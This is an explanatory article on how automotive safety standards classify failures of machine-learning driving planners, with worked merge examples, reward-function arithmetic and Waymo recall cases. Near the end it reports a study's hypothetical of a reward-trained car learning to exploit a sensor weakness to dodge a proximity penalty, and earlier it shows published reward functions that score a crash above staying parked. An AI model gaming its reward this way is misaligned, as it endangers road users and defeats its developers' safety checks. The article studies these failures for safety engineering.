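# Defect or design limit: how safety certification classifies the failures of machine learning planners

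## What a planner does and what it means for one to fail

Safety certification is the work of establishing, before and after a product goes into use, that it is safe enough. For a driverless car, this includes the planner, the component that chooses an action or a path from a description of the surroundings. It decides, for example, when to stop at a junction, which gap to merge into, and how far to swing around a parked van. Some planners minimise a cost function, some learn from driving data, and many do both. Every planner sometimes chooses badly, and engineers and officials must then classify the failure. A defect is a failure or property that the responsible party must correct, though each standard and body of law has its own test for one. A design limit is a missing capability that the developer knew about and declared in advance, and that was accepted as part of the approval.

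### From sensors to motion

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developer designed it for. The software repeats a loop of functions, which *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey of AI in physical machines, lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and laser range measurements (lidar) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks the car's path among them, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

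*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into three layers. Route planning finds the way through the road network, behaviour planning decides whether to follow, change lane or yield, and trajectory planning works out the exact path and speed for the next few seconds. The planner takes in a route, a lane map, the car's position and speed, and the surrounding objects with their predicted movements. It outputs either a trajectory, which is a list of timed positions, or acceleration and steering commands.

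A planner chooses a path using only the description of the scene it receives. If perception misses a row of cones, the planner can pick the best path for that description and still send the car into a work zone.

Newer systems separate these functions less clearly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software of Alphabet's driverless taxi company as one large model that predicts other road users, produces the map and generates the trajectory, while still outputting explicit objects and lanes that other software can check. A pure end-to-end model goes from raw pixels to steering without these intermediate outputs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software said that competitors' growing reliance on end-to-end models introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells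 the alternative. An investigator of an end-to-end system has no separate planner to examine, so "planner" refers to the whole model insofar as it chooses the action.

### Three kinds of planner

The oldest kind treats driving as an optimisation problem. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the planner looks N steps ahead and solves

minimise  J₁(x₁, u₁) + J₂(x₂, u₂) + … + J_N(x_N)

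subject to  xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ)  and  xᵢ in the free space.

Here xᵢ is the car's state at step i (position, heading, speed), uᵢ is the steering and acceleration at that step, f is a model of how the car responds, and the free space is everywhere the car can be without hitting something. J is the cost, typically a weighted sum of terms such as lost time, discomfort and closeness to other vehicles. The planner discards any path that breaks a constraint, such as one that goes through another car. Hard braking only raises the cost, so the planner will choose a path that includes it if every other allowed path has a higher cost.

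Many planners score a handful of candidate trajectories instead of solving the whole planning problem. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes PDM-Closed, which generates 15 trajectories (five target speeds at each of three positions across the lane), simulates them, scores each for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and keeps the best. This method may miss the ideal path, but its computing time is predictable, and after a bad choice an engineer can print the 15 scores and see which term decided it. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives ease of auditing as one reason rule-based planners remain in use.

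There is no such printout for a learned planner. Developers train it by imitation, to reproduce what expert drivers did in recorded situations, or by reinforcement learning, in which it drives in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. Waymo uses reinforcement learning at large scale and also trains on corrected versions of its cars' own mistakes. Nobody has to write "stop for a school bus" into a learned planner, but it must learn that behaviour from the examples or the rewards. Hu and colleagues point out that real driving data is incomplete and uneven, so theory gives little basis for predicting how a trained network will behave in situations unlike its training set.

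Hybrid planners put rules around a trained model. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a rule-based fallback layer to a planner trained by imitation, drove it in San Francisco, and reported large gains in safety and comfort over the trained planner alone. In the more recent *Mosaic*, a learned planner and the rule-based PDM-Closed each propose a trajectory. A shared check rejects any proposal that leads to an at-fault collision within two seconds. The program then scores the remaining proposals, giving time to collision a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2, and multiplies the result by safety scores, so a zero on any safety score makes the total zero. If neither proposal passes the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared. In simulation, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions, and the combination caused 16.

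Sixteen is still a fair number, and the check is narrow. It assumes that every other road user keeps a constant velocity, and it looks only for collisions. A car that pulled away past a stopped school bus would pass the check if no child was in view yet. Waymo's validation layer is broader. It tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

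### A bad choice from correct code

Reinforcement learning uses rewards where planning uses costs, but a reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the same calculation works for both. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calculates the scores of three simple one-kilometre trips using the reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator. The car earns a point per metre and a little for gaining speed, and loses points for collision damage and leaving its lane.

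| | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed gained (60 km/h) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

A planner that maximises this total chooses the crash over staying parked, because the crash scores 501 points higher. The problem is the weight on collision damage. The arithmetic is correct, and the code runs as written.

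It is hard to choose a crash penalty large enough to fix this. If a crash loses 10,000 points, crashing halfway scores about −9,499, which nine and a half successful trips at 1,003 points each would offset. Driving would therefore still score higher than staying parked for any car that averages more than about ten kilometres between crashes. Knox and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on nine published reward functions. Seven scored a certain crash above parking. The other two would score driving above parking even with crashes as frequent as roughly one per kilometre and one per 110 metres. None required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The reward functions came from research projects, one of them a racing video game, and the scores rest on assumed trip lengths and speeds, so they don't measure the safety of any car on sale. But the same kind of error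 can arise in any planner that trades one quantity against another.

Something similar happened on public roads in 2025. Waymo described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's cars had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 a software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The system then sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as being in the way, and the car drove on. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hit. Waymo did not mention a broken part or a coding mistake. The remedy gave staying stopped for the bus a higher priority than getting out of the way.

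### Four explanations for one action

A car could drive into a freeway lane closed by cones for at least four reasons, and a video of the event would look the same in each case. A programmer may have mixed up two units, so that the software placed the cones ten metres from where they stood. The software may have located the cones correctly, but its developers had penalized braking in fast traffic too heavily relative to entering a closed lane. The training data may have held very few night-time closures, so the model treated the cones as clutter. Or the developer may have excluded freeways under construction from the system's operational design domain (ODD).

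Engineers take their terms for these from two road-vehicle standards. The mixed-up units are a fault, which in ISO 26262 means an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. The badly set cost and the thin training data look more like functional insufficiencies, which in ISO 21448 are gaps in specification or performance that can cause a hazard although nothing is broken. The gap is a specification insufficiency if the developers described the required behaviour wrongly or incompletely, and a performance insufficiency if they described it adequately but the technology does not achieve it in some conditions. The closure at night is the triggering condition, the external circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. ISO 21448, published as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), expressly includes unexpected behaviour from a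 decision-making algorithm among the hazards that can arise in a fault-free system.

Real failures do not always fit a single category. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The cause could be a wrong objective, a perception failure, or both. The remedy addressed both possibilities with better recognition, a different order of priorities, and lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The validation layer, which Waymo had described publicly five months earlier, had not kept the cars out of these lanes.

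### Who decides, and what follows

The developer classifies a failure first, because it has the logs. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee ordered the school-bus fix on 30 October 2025. A separate Safety Board decided on 2 December to treat the matter as a recall, after considering factors including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

An assessor is an independent expert who checks the developer's reasoning, usually before release. The main document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The approval authority is the government body that then grants or refuses permission. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June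 2026. The regulation requires a safety case from the manufacturer and, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), audited safety management and driving at least as good as a competent human's. The European Union has had its own approval procedure since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts later, through recalls. In a recall, the manufacturer must give notice of a safety defect and remedy it for free, and a software update counts as a remedy. Waymo owns all the cars in its school-bus recall and had updated them before it filed the report. The regulator can still question whether a remedy worked. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars. Most of the school-bus violations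 happened after the company said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

If someone is hurt and sues, a court then applies its own definition of a defect. These parties use different tests, so they can classify the same event differently. The school-bus behaviour fits the engineers' idea of a functional insufficiency, in which nothing is broken, and it was also a safety defect under US recall law.

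Whether a failure counts as a defect or a design limit affects what people must do about it. A defect usually leads to a repair, but restricting where or when the system operates is quicker. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that, according to NHTSA (2026), could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on higher-speed roads. Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that in the meantime, because it had not finished a repair, it had narrowed the system's approved scope of operation through weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads likely to flood. Authorities can also impose restrictions. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones.

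Disclosing a limit is useful when someone can work around it. ISO 21448 treats the user's understanding of a system's limitations as essential to safety, which makes sense when a driver is ready to take over. A robotaxi passenger cannot do much with a warning, so for driverless cars disclosure mostly means declaring the operational design domain (ODD) to the authority.

Accepting a failure means changing nothing in response. If a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a car doing 50 km/h, no planner can stop the car in time, so an approval has to allow for some such collisions. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures and that the responsible parties judge acceptable. Some assessors decide whether a particular collision falls within it by checking whether a reference driver model, a formula or simulation of a competent human driver, would have avoided the collision.

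## How the automotive standards separate faults from insufficiencies

Carmakers and assessors use three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to classify a planner's failures. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to trained models. ISO wrote none of them specifically for planners.

### ISO 26262: malfunctions

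ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. It describes a malfunction as a chain of fault, error and failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an item or an element to fail. An item is a vehicle-level system or function, such as automated lane changing, and an element is a part of an item, such as the planner's software. An error is a discrepancy between a value the system computed, observed or measured and the correct value. A failure is the "termination of an intended behavior" of the element or item.

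In a planner, the fault might be a line of code that reads the wrong variable. The error is the wrong distance it produces, and the failure is a lane change that leaves too little room. A fault can remain in the code for years without producing an error if the car never encounters a situation where that line matters.

Software engineers often say that an error causes a fault, whereas in ISO 26262 a fault can cause an error. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the meanings of these terms vary between standards, and adopts a software vocabulary in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is the resulting flaw in the program. An assessor therefore has to know which vocabulary an incident report follows.

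The introduction to ISO (2018) includes two types of failure in functional safety, random hardware failures and systematic failures. A memory chip wearing out is a random hardware failure. Engineers can't predict when a given chip will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate across many chips, and the standard tolerates a low enough rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, coding or manufacture. Every car with the mistake fails in the same way under the same conditions, and only changing the design or the process removes it. Software does not wear out, so a failure caused by a bug in a planner is always systematic.

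The amount of work the standard requires depends on the risk. The developer rates each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and controllability, meaning how easily the people involved can avoid harm (C1 to C3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table of levels, which depend only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, meaning the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. For software with an ASIL, the standard requires written safety requirements, verification of each unit of code, integration tests, and tests of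 the software embedded in its hardware, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

ISO 26262 starts from a description of the intended behaviour and covers only departures from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method BMW used to develop and get approval for its first system that lets a driver look away, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses potholes as an example. If nobody wrote a requirement that the car adapt its speed to a bad road surface, then driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the analysis will produce no safety requirement or safety mechanism for it.

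They think the bigger obstacle is ISO 26262's principle that developers resolve every error they identify. This works for bugs, but not for a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre, because enough testing will always find cases that violate it. Developers can reduce the number of such cases, but they can't promise that none will occur in the next combination of light, clothing and background. Outside random hardware failures, the standard has no good way to handle a component that is inherently a little unreliable.

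### ISO 21448: systems that work as built

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". It excludes cybersecurity threats, long-established functions such as airbags and stability control, and faults that ISO 26262 covers.

Functional insufficiencies lie either in the specification, for the whole vehicle or for one element of it, or in performance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give examples of all three. A rule for the vehicle may prescribe too little braking in some scenario, the specified range of the object detector may be too short for the roads where the car will drive, or the detector may miss too many obstacles.

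An insufficiency is harmless until a triggering condition activates it. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, an element then gives a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, such as not braking. This behaviour becomes a hazardous event only if the scenario could lead to harm, for instance because a stopped car is ahead. Even then, the other driver might move out of the way and avoid harm. An insufficiency might therefore be triggered many times without anyone noticing, for example if an overcast sky causes missed detections on an empty road.

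They also point out that a single wrong output seldom matters. A vehicle can make up for missing a stopped car in one camera frame by braking slightly harder afterwards, but not for missing it throughout the approach. So they propose that analysts describe hazardous errors as patterns over time. They see another difficulty in planning. ISO 26262 defines an error by comparison with a "true, specified or theoretically correct" value. Perception has such a value, because the pedestrian really is at some distance from the car, but a plan has no such ground truth. An analyst can only judge a plan's quality or how far it departs from a desired policy, so the specification largely determines whether the planner made an error at all.

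The ISO 21448 process starts with the specification, including the car's operating conditions and driving policy. The developer then identifies hazards and sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable. If a hazard could injure someone and people could not generally control it, the developer searches for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that might cause it, and estimates how likely they are. If the risk meets the criteria, testing begins. If it does not, the developer modifies the system and repeats the analysis. After release, the developer monitors for new problems and feeds them back into the process. Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 21448 allows a known weakness to remain if the residual risk meets the criteria.

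ISO (2022) divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows a truck in daylight and keeps its distance | Low sun blinds the camera, as tests have shown |
| Unknown | A road user nobody thought of, whom the car handles well | A road user nobody thought of, whom the car endangers |

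The developer deals with a known hazardous scenario by changing the system or by showing that the scenario is rare and mild enough to accept. Unknown hazardous scenarios first have to be found through road driving, simulation under varied conditions, and study of crash records. The developer can then deal with them in the same way. After long exploration, the developer can argue that few unknown hazardous scenarios remain, but cannot list them.

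### ISO/PAS 8800: trained models

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full international standard and with less agreement among its members. ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements, and it concentrates on machine learning.

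In its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the division between the two older standards, assigning malfunctions of an AI system to adapted clauses of ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies to an extension of ISO 21448. An engineer therefore has to split the system before starting. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) does this for a model that estimates how much charge a battery holds. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI model and the AI system around it, and ISO 26262 to the conventional parts. ISO 21448 does not apply in that case because the battery estimate involves no complex sensors, but a planner in traffic needs all three standards.

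In clause 6.7, ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model for the insufficiencies. Its chain starts with the root cause in development, which is further back than the chain in ISO 21448 starts. The root cause leaves an insufficiency in the model, a triggering condition activates it, the model's output is wrong, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a webinar by a software vendor and a safety consultancy, lists three classes of root cause. The cause may lie in the data, for example in how the developers collected it; in the design, for example in how they optimised the model's parameters; or in inadequate safety requirements for the model. Each class has its own clause of required work, so the root cause determines which documents an investigator opens.

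Clause 6.7 also classifies errors by their impact on safety. For example, a planner might underestimate how fast a vehicle is approaching from behind by 1 metre per second. If that vehicle is 80 metres back, the planner makes the same choice it would have made with the correct speed, but at 32 metres the error might change its choice. According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, developers must take measures against the risk from errors that contribute to a hazard, as well as measures to make each component meet its own safety requirements.

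Hawkins also lists the documents that the specification requires, including a record of the AI system's known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space where they occur. If the model does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only for some inputs, the developer must report this to the people responsible for the rest of the vehicle, who can then add protection. The record shows only that the developer knew about a weakness, so someone still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe despite it.

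### One unsafe merge with three causes

In a constructed example of the classification, a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a motorway and is planning to move one lane to the left. A motorcycle 20 metres behind it is travelling at 30 metres per second, so the gap is closing at 10 metres per second.

The planner's cost function puts a prohibitive cost on any merge that leaves less than a required gap d, where v is the closing speed in metres per second:

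d = 5 + v + v²/5 metres

The rider covers v metres during a one-second reaction time, then needs v²/5 metres to shed the difference in speed at a moderate 2.5 metres per second squared, and 5 metres remain as a margin. At a closing speed of 10, the required gap is 5 + 10 + 20 = 35 metres. The planner should wait. It merges instead, in each of these three versions:

| Version | Closing speed used | Required gap | Gap measured | Decision |
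|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct planner | 10 | 35 m | 20 m | Wait |
| Coding error | −10 | 15 m | 20 m | Merge |
| Motorcycles between lanes omitted | 10, for a car further back | 35 m | 60 m | Merge |
| Closing speed misjudged at dusk | 5 | 15 m | 20 m | Merge |

The rider faces the same situation every time. After one second only 10 metres are left, and the rider must brake at 5 metres per second squared to avoid contact, double the rate used in the formula. If the rider takes half a second longer to react, the required braking rises to 10 metres per second squared, about the limit on dry asphalt.

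In the coding error, a programmer subtracted the two speeds in the wrong order, so the program calculates a closing speed of −10 and a required gap of 5 − 10 + 20 = 15 metres. This is a fault in the sense of ISO 26262, and because it is in the software, the resulting failure is systematic. A collision with a motorcyclist at motorway speed is S3, and changing lanes in front of faster traffic is common enough for E4. If the analyst thinks riders could hardly avoid the crash, controllability is C3 and the sum of 10 gives ASIL D. An analyst who thinks most riders would brake in time chooses C2, which gives ASIL C.

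The developer has to correct the line even if the bug rarely matters, because ISO 26262 works on the principle of resolving identified errors. An assessor would ask for the written requirement that the code violated, the link from that requirement to the code and its tests, and a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. The assessor would also ask why nobody caught the bug earlier. Perhaps every existing test had the following vehicle travelling at the car's own speed. The closing speed v would then be zero, and the right and wrong versions would both give 5 metres, so those tests could not have found the bug. The remedy would include tests at other closing speeds and a search for the same mistake elsewhere in the program.

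**The missing motorcycles.** The code correctly implements its specification, which requires the planner to measure the gap to the next vehicle *in the target lane*. A motorcyclist is riding along the line between two lanes, which is legal in some places in slow traffic and which some riders also do in faster traffic. The planner ignores the motorcycle and measures the gap to a car 60 metres back. Under ISO 21448, this is an insufficiency of specification at vehicle level, and the motorcycle between the lanes is the triggering condition. Under ISO 26262 alone it would go unnoticed, like the pothole, because the code meets its requirement.

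The repair is to rewrite the requirement, for example so that the planner considers every road user whose path the car would cross. With that wording, the planner detects a 20-metre gap and waits. The developer then has to repeat the hazard analysis, because the new rule can cause new problems, such as a car that never merges beside a slow queue of motorcycles. The scenario was in the unknown hazardous area before the first incident. It is now known, but counts as not hazardous only once tests confirm the fix.

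An assessor would ask how the developer drew up the list of road users and manoeuvres, and whether anyone had compared it with traffic law and crash records. Track tests and simulations with riders at different speeds would have to support the new rule. The hardest question is what else the list omits, such as cyclists who filter between lanes or an ambulance that drives down the middle. The developer can answer only by showing that it has searched for omissions and has a plan for monitoring the fleet.

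In this version the specification includes motorcycles and the code is correct. A trained model inside the planner estimates closing speed from camera images. At dusk, when it sees a single headlight, it estimates 5 metres per second when the true speed is 10. The planner then calculates a required gap of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 metres, the same as with the coding error. This is a performance insufficiency, though some engineers would call the trained weights faulty. ISO 21448 applies, with dusk and the single headlight as the triggering condition, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies because a trained model produced the wrong number.

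The developer has to find the root cause. The training data may have included few motorcycles at dusk. The model may work at a resolution too coarse to tell a near dim light from a far bright one. Or the requirement may have set an average accuracy that the model meets despite its errors at dusk, because it performs so well in daylight. In that last case, what looked like purely a performance weakness came from a badly written requirement.

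Hawkins' example of a model that detects stop signs shows what evidence an assessor could expect. The safety requirement is that the model correctly detects signs in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres of them. The developers start with about 52,000 images from German roads and remove signs not used in Britain. They find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. People outside the development team assemble the test set and include extra images of the hardest conditions. The developers then make the images steadily hazier until the model misses its target, and record how much haze that takes. The numbers are illustrative and the task is far simpler than judging a merge, but the same steps would suit the dusk model: set an error limit for closing speed, check how many dusk motorcycles the data contains, retrain, and test independently at falling light levels.

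If the model is still weak at dusk, the team records and reports the weakness. The vehicle's engineers could then add 5 metres per second to every speed estimate made in low light. The planner would require the correct 35 metres and wait for the motorcycle. But it would also require 35 metres for a follower that really was closing at 5 metres per second and needed only 15, so the car would miss many safe gaps. The engineers could instead use radar, which measures speed directly, or keep the car off motorways at dusk, which turns the weakness into an operating limit.

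### Failures that do not fit

The division works well in the example because each version has one cause. Whether an error counts as a fault also depends on how detailed the specification is. Suppose the deceleration figure in the gap formula is 5 but should be 2.5. If the specification gives 2.5 and a programmer typed 5, the error is a fault. If the specification only requires a "comfortable" gap and an engineer chose 5 while tuning the planner, the code doesn't contradict the specification, so the error is an insufficiency of specification. The more exact the specification is, the more of a planner's bad choices count as faults. A developer with vague requirements will find few faults, so the ratio of faults to insufficiencies is a poor measure of quality.

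Other failures occur only when both kinds of cause are present. In their catalogue of sensor problems, Possenti and colleagues classify hardware, calibration and software problems as faults under the strict ISO 26262 definition, and rain, fog and other interference as insufficiencies and triggering conditions under ISO 21448. They put combinations of these problems in a separate category, synergistic faults, which often fall under both standards.

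The merging example shows why this is awkward. Suppose a slightly misaligned camera lowers the estimate of closing speed by 2.5 metres per second, and dusk lowers it by another 2.5. With either one alone, the planner estimates 7.5 metres per second, requires 5 + 7.5 + 11.25 = 23.75 metres, and waits. With both, it estimates 5 metres per second, requires 15 metres, and merges. An ISO 26262 team that tests the misaligned camera in daylight will rate the fault as harmless. An ISO 21448 team that tests a healthy camera at dusk will find no hazard either. Werling and colleagues warn of such gaps in responsibility where the standards meet, and of duplicated work where they overlap.

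The two standards also rate risk differently, so a hazard labelled QM under ISO 26262, which needs no special measures there, can still need a full assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software may mistake a road beside the motorway for the motorway itself and offer the feature there. Their ISO 26262 analysis rates this hazard S2, E2 and C2, a sum of 6, so the label is QM, and they note that the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448, however, requires an assessment of residual risk for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, however rare it is. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that a QM label should never excuse an AI component from the ISO 21448 analysis. The example is a paper analysis with assumed risk figures, but the conclusion follows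 from the two rating rules and would hold for a planner too.

Driver assistance hides many of these problems. As Werling and colleagues explain, a lane-keeping assistant can have a simple cap on steering force, developed to ASIL D, that prevents any swerve a driver could not correct. The driver corrects the remaining errors, and the developer can show by road testing that the assistant loses the lane no more than, say, once in 1,000 hours. The cap falls under ISO 26262 and the rate under ISO 21448, and the two analyses barely overlap. A driverless car has nobody to correct small errors and may need to steer hard to avoid a crash, so both analyses place heavy demands on the same software.

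### Proposals for joining the two analyses

Werling and colleagues propose a single analysis. For each hazardous scenario they estimate how often each component will fail to do its job, for whatever reason, and simulate the combined effect. In one of their illustrations, a car brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, they put the failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that at least two sensors miss is then

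p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one encounter in 90,000. Testing the whole car as a sealed box would take roughly 100 times as much data to support the same figure. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and a downpour that blinds the camera and weakens the lidar breaks this assumption. The paper treats it as a first step and includes a separate analysis of failures that occur together.

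The method supported BMW's approval, which counts in its favour, but the evidence comes from BMW's own engineers and a system that handled only slow motorway jams. The method is also narrower in scope than the standards, because an assessor can use a combined probability to judge how risky the car is, but not whether the remedy is a corrected line of code, a better specification or more data.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima keep the causes separate and work backwards from the dangerous behaviour to the errors inside the system that would be enough to produce it. In the merge, the planner accepts a 20-metre gap when 5 + v + v²/5 is at most 20, so v, its estimate of closing speed, must be about 6.5 metres per second or lower. The true closing speed is 10, so an underestimate of 3.5 or more is dangerous if it lasts until the car is committed to the lane. A limit on how often such underestimates may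 occur then applies to the sensor, the software and the trained model alike. This analysis would expose the combination of the misaligned camera and dusk, because their underestimates of 2.5 each add up to more than 3.5. It would not help with the motorcycle between lanes, because it starts from a list of intended behaviours and scenarios that did not include such riders.

Testing for mixed causes also requires data. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds 94 types of simulated problems to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, at four levels of severity, and labels each frame with the problem type. The software imitates symptoms in the recordings, so someone would still have to run a planner on the altered data to see whether its choices change.

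### Revisions in progress

ISO is revising all three documents. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, has had the status "to be revised" since July 2024. ISO 21448 has the same status, and ISO/PAS 8800 received it on 10 February 2026. Two early proposals to replace ISO/PAS 8800 with another publicly available specification, divided into parts, did not go ahead. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for a full international standard instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain the definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* the general requirements for any type of AI. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. Work also began in June 2026 on a companion report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which the German standards body DIN lists among its projects.

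The new projects are at an early stage, and the 2024 specification remains the published text. Their scope describes the risk as undesired behaviour "due to AI errors", whereas the 2024 text lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately. Part 1 will have to define "AI error" and specify how to classify a failure caused by both a fault and an insufficiency.

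## Whether a trained model's wrong output is a fault

The planner that misjudged a motorcycle's speed at dusk had a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448, although some engineers would call its trained weights faulty. The label matters because under ISO 26262, developers should resolve every fault they find, whereas ISO 21448 allows a known insufficiency to remain if the residual risk is acceptable. Engineers disagree about the label because a trained model has no line of code that contradicts a written requirement. Its behavior comes from millions of weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusted until the model's outputs fitted a set of examples.

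Some engineers treat each wrong output as evidence of a flaw in the data or the training. Others hold that a model without a complete specification cannot violate one, so its errors are insufficiencies rather than faults. A third group expects every model to have an error rate and would handle it statistically, as engineers handle failures of electronic parts.

### A flaw in the data or the training

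The concept of a systematic failure in ISO 26262 comes from IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), reproduces the IEC 61508 definition, in which a systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and only changing the design or a similar factor can eliminate it.

Trained networks fit this definition well. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so the network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. If it classifies a certain headlight as a motorcycle closing at 5 metres per second, every car with that software will make the same error on the same image. Replacing the computer will not help, so the developer has to retrain the model or change the design around it.

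In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) looked for faults and failures unique to machine learning. A neuron that randomly changes its connections points to an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the network's structure, learning algorithm or training set are unique to machine learning, but they lead to incorrect outputs for some inputs, as do most failures of conventional software. They conclude that the existing failure analysis in ISO 26262 applies. They also consider a car that learns from rewards, which might avoid the penalty for driving too close to other cars by learning to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it does not register how close it is. They trace this to a fault in the reward function.

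Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) propose in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* to handle machine learning within the existing ISO 26262 documents instead of writing a new standard. They suspect that missing labels and badly divided training and test data explain some weaknesses of published object detectors, and their scheme would include such problems in ordinary safety reviews. But they borrow the approach of ISO 21448 for rare situations that cause hazards without a system failure, so they do not expect the word "fault" to cover every hazard.

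Attributing a wrong output to a fault works when an investigator can identify the flaw. If annotators labeled cones as litter against their instructions, the developer can correct the labels, retrain the model, and check the same annotators' other work. The attribution works badly when every step followed its plan and the model still errs. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition, but any finite training set has few examples of some situations, so such gaps are normal for trained models.

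Salay and colleagues accept much of this. They assume that a trained model will fail periodically. They think more or better data alone is unlikely to make the error rate low enough for high integrity levels, because each thing that can vary multiplies the number of possible situations. They recommend adding protection, such as a second recogniser with a different model and training set, or limiting the model to actions known to be safe. They also checked the 34 techniques that the first edition of ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40%, such as a rule against reusing variable names, did not apply to trained models.

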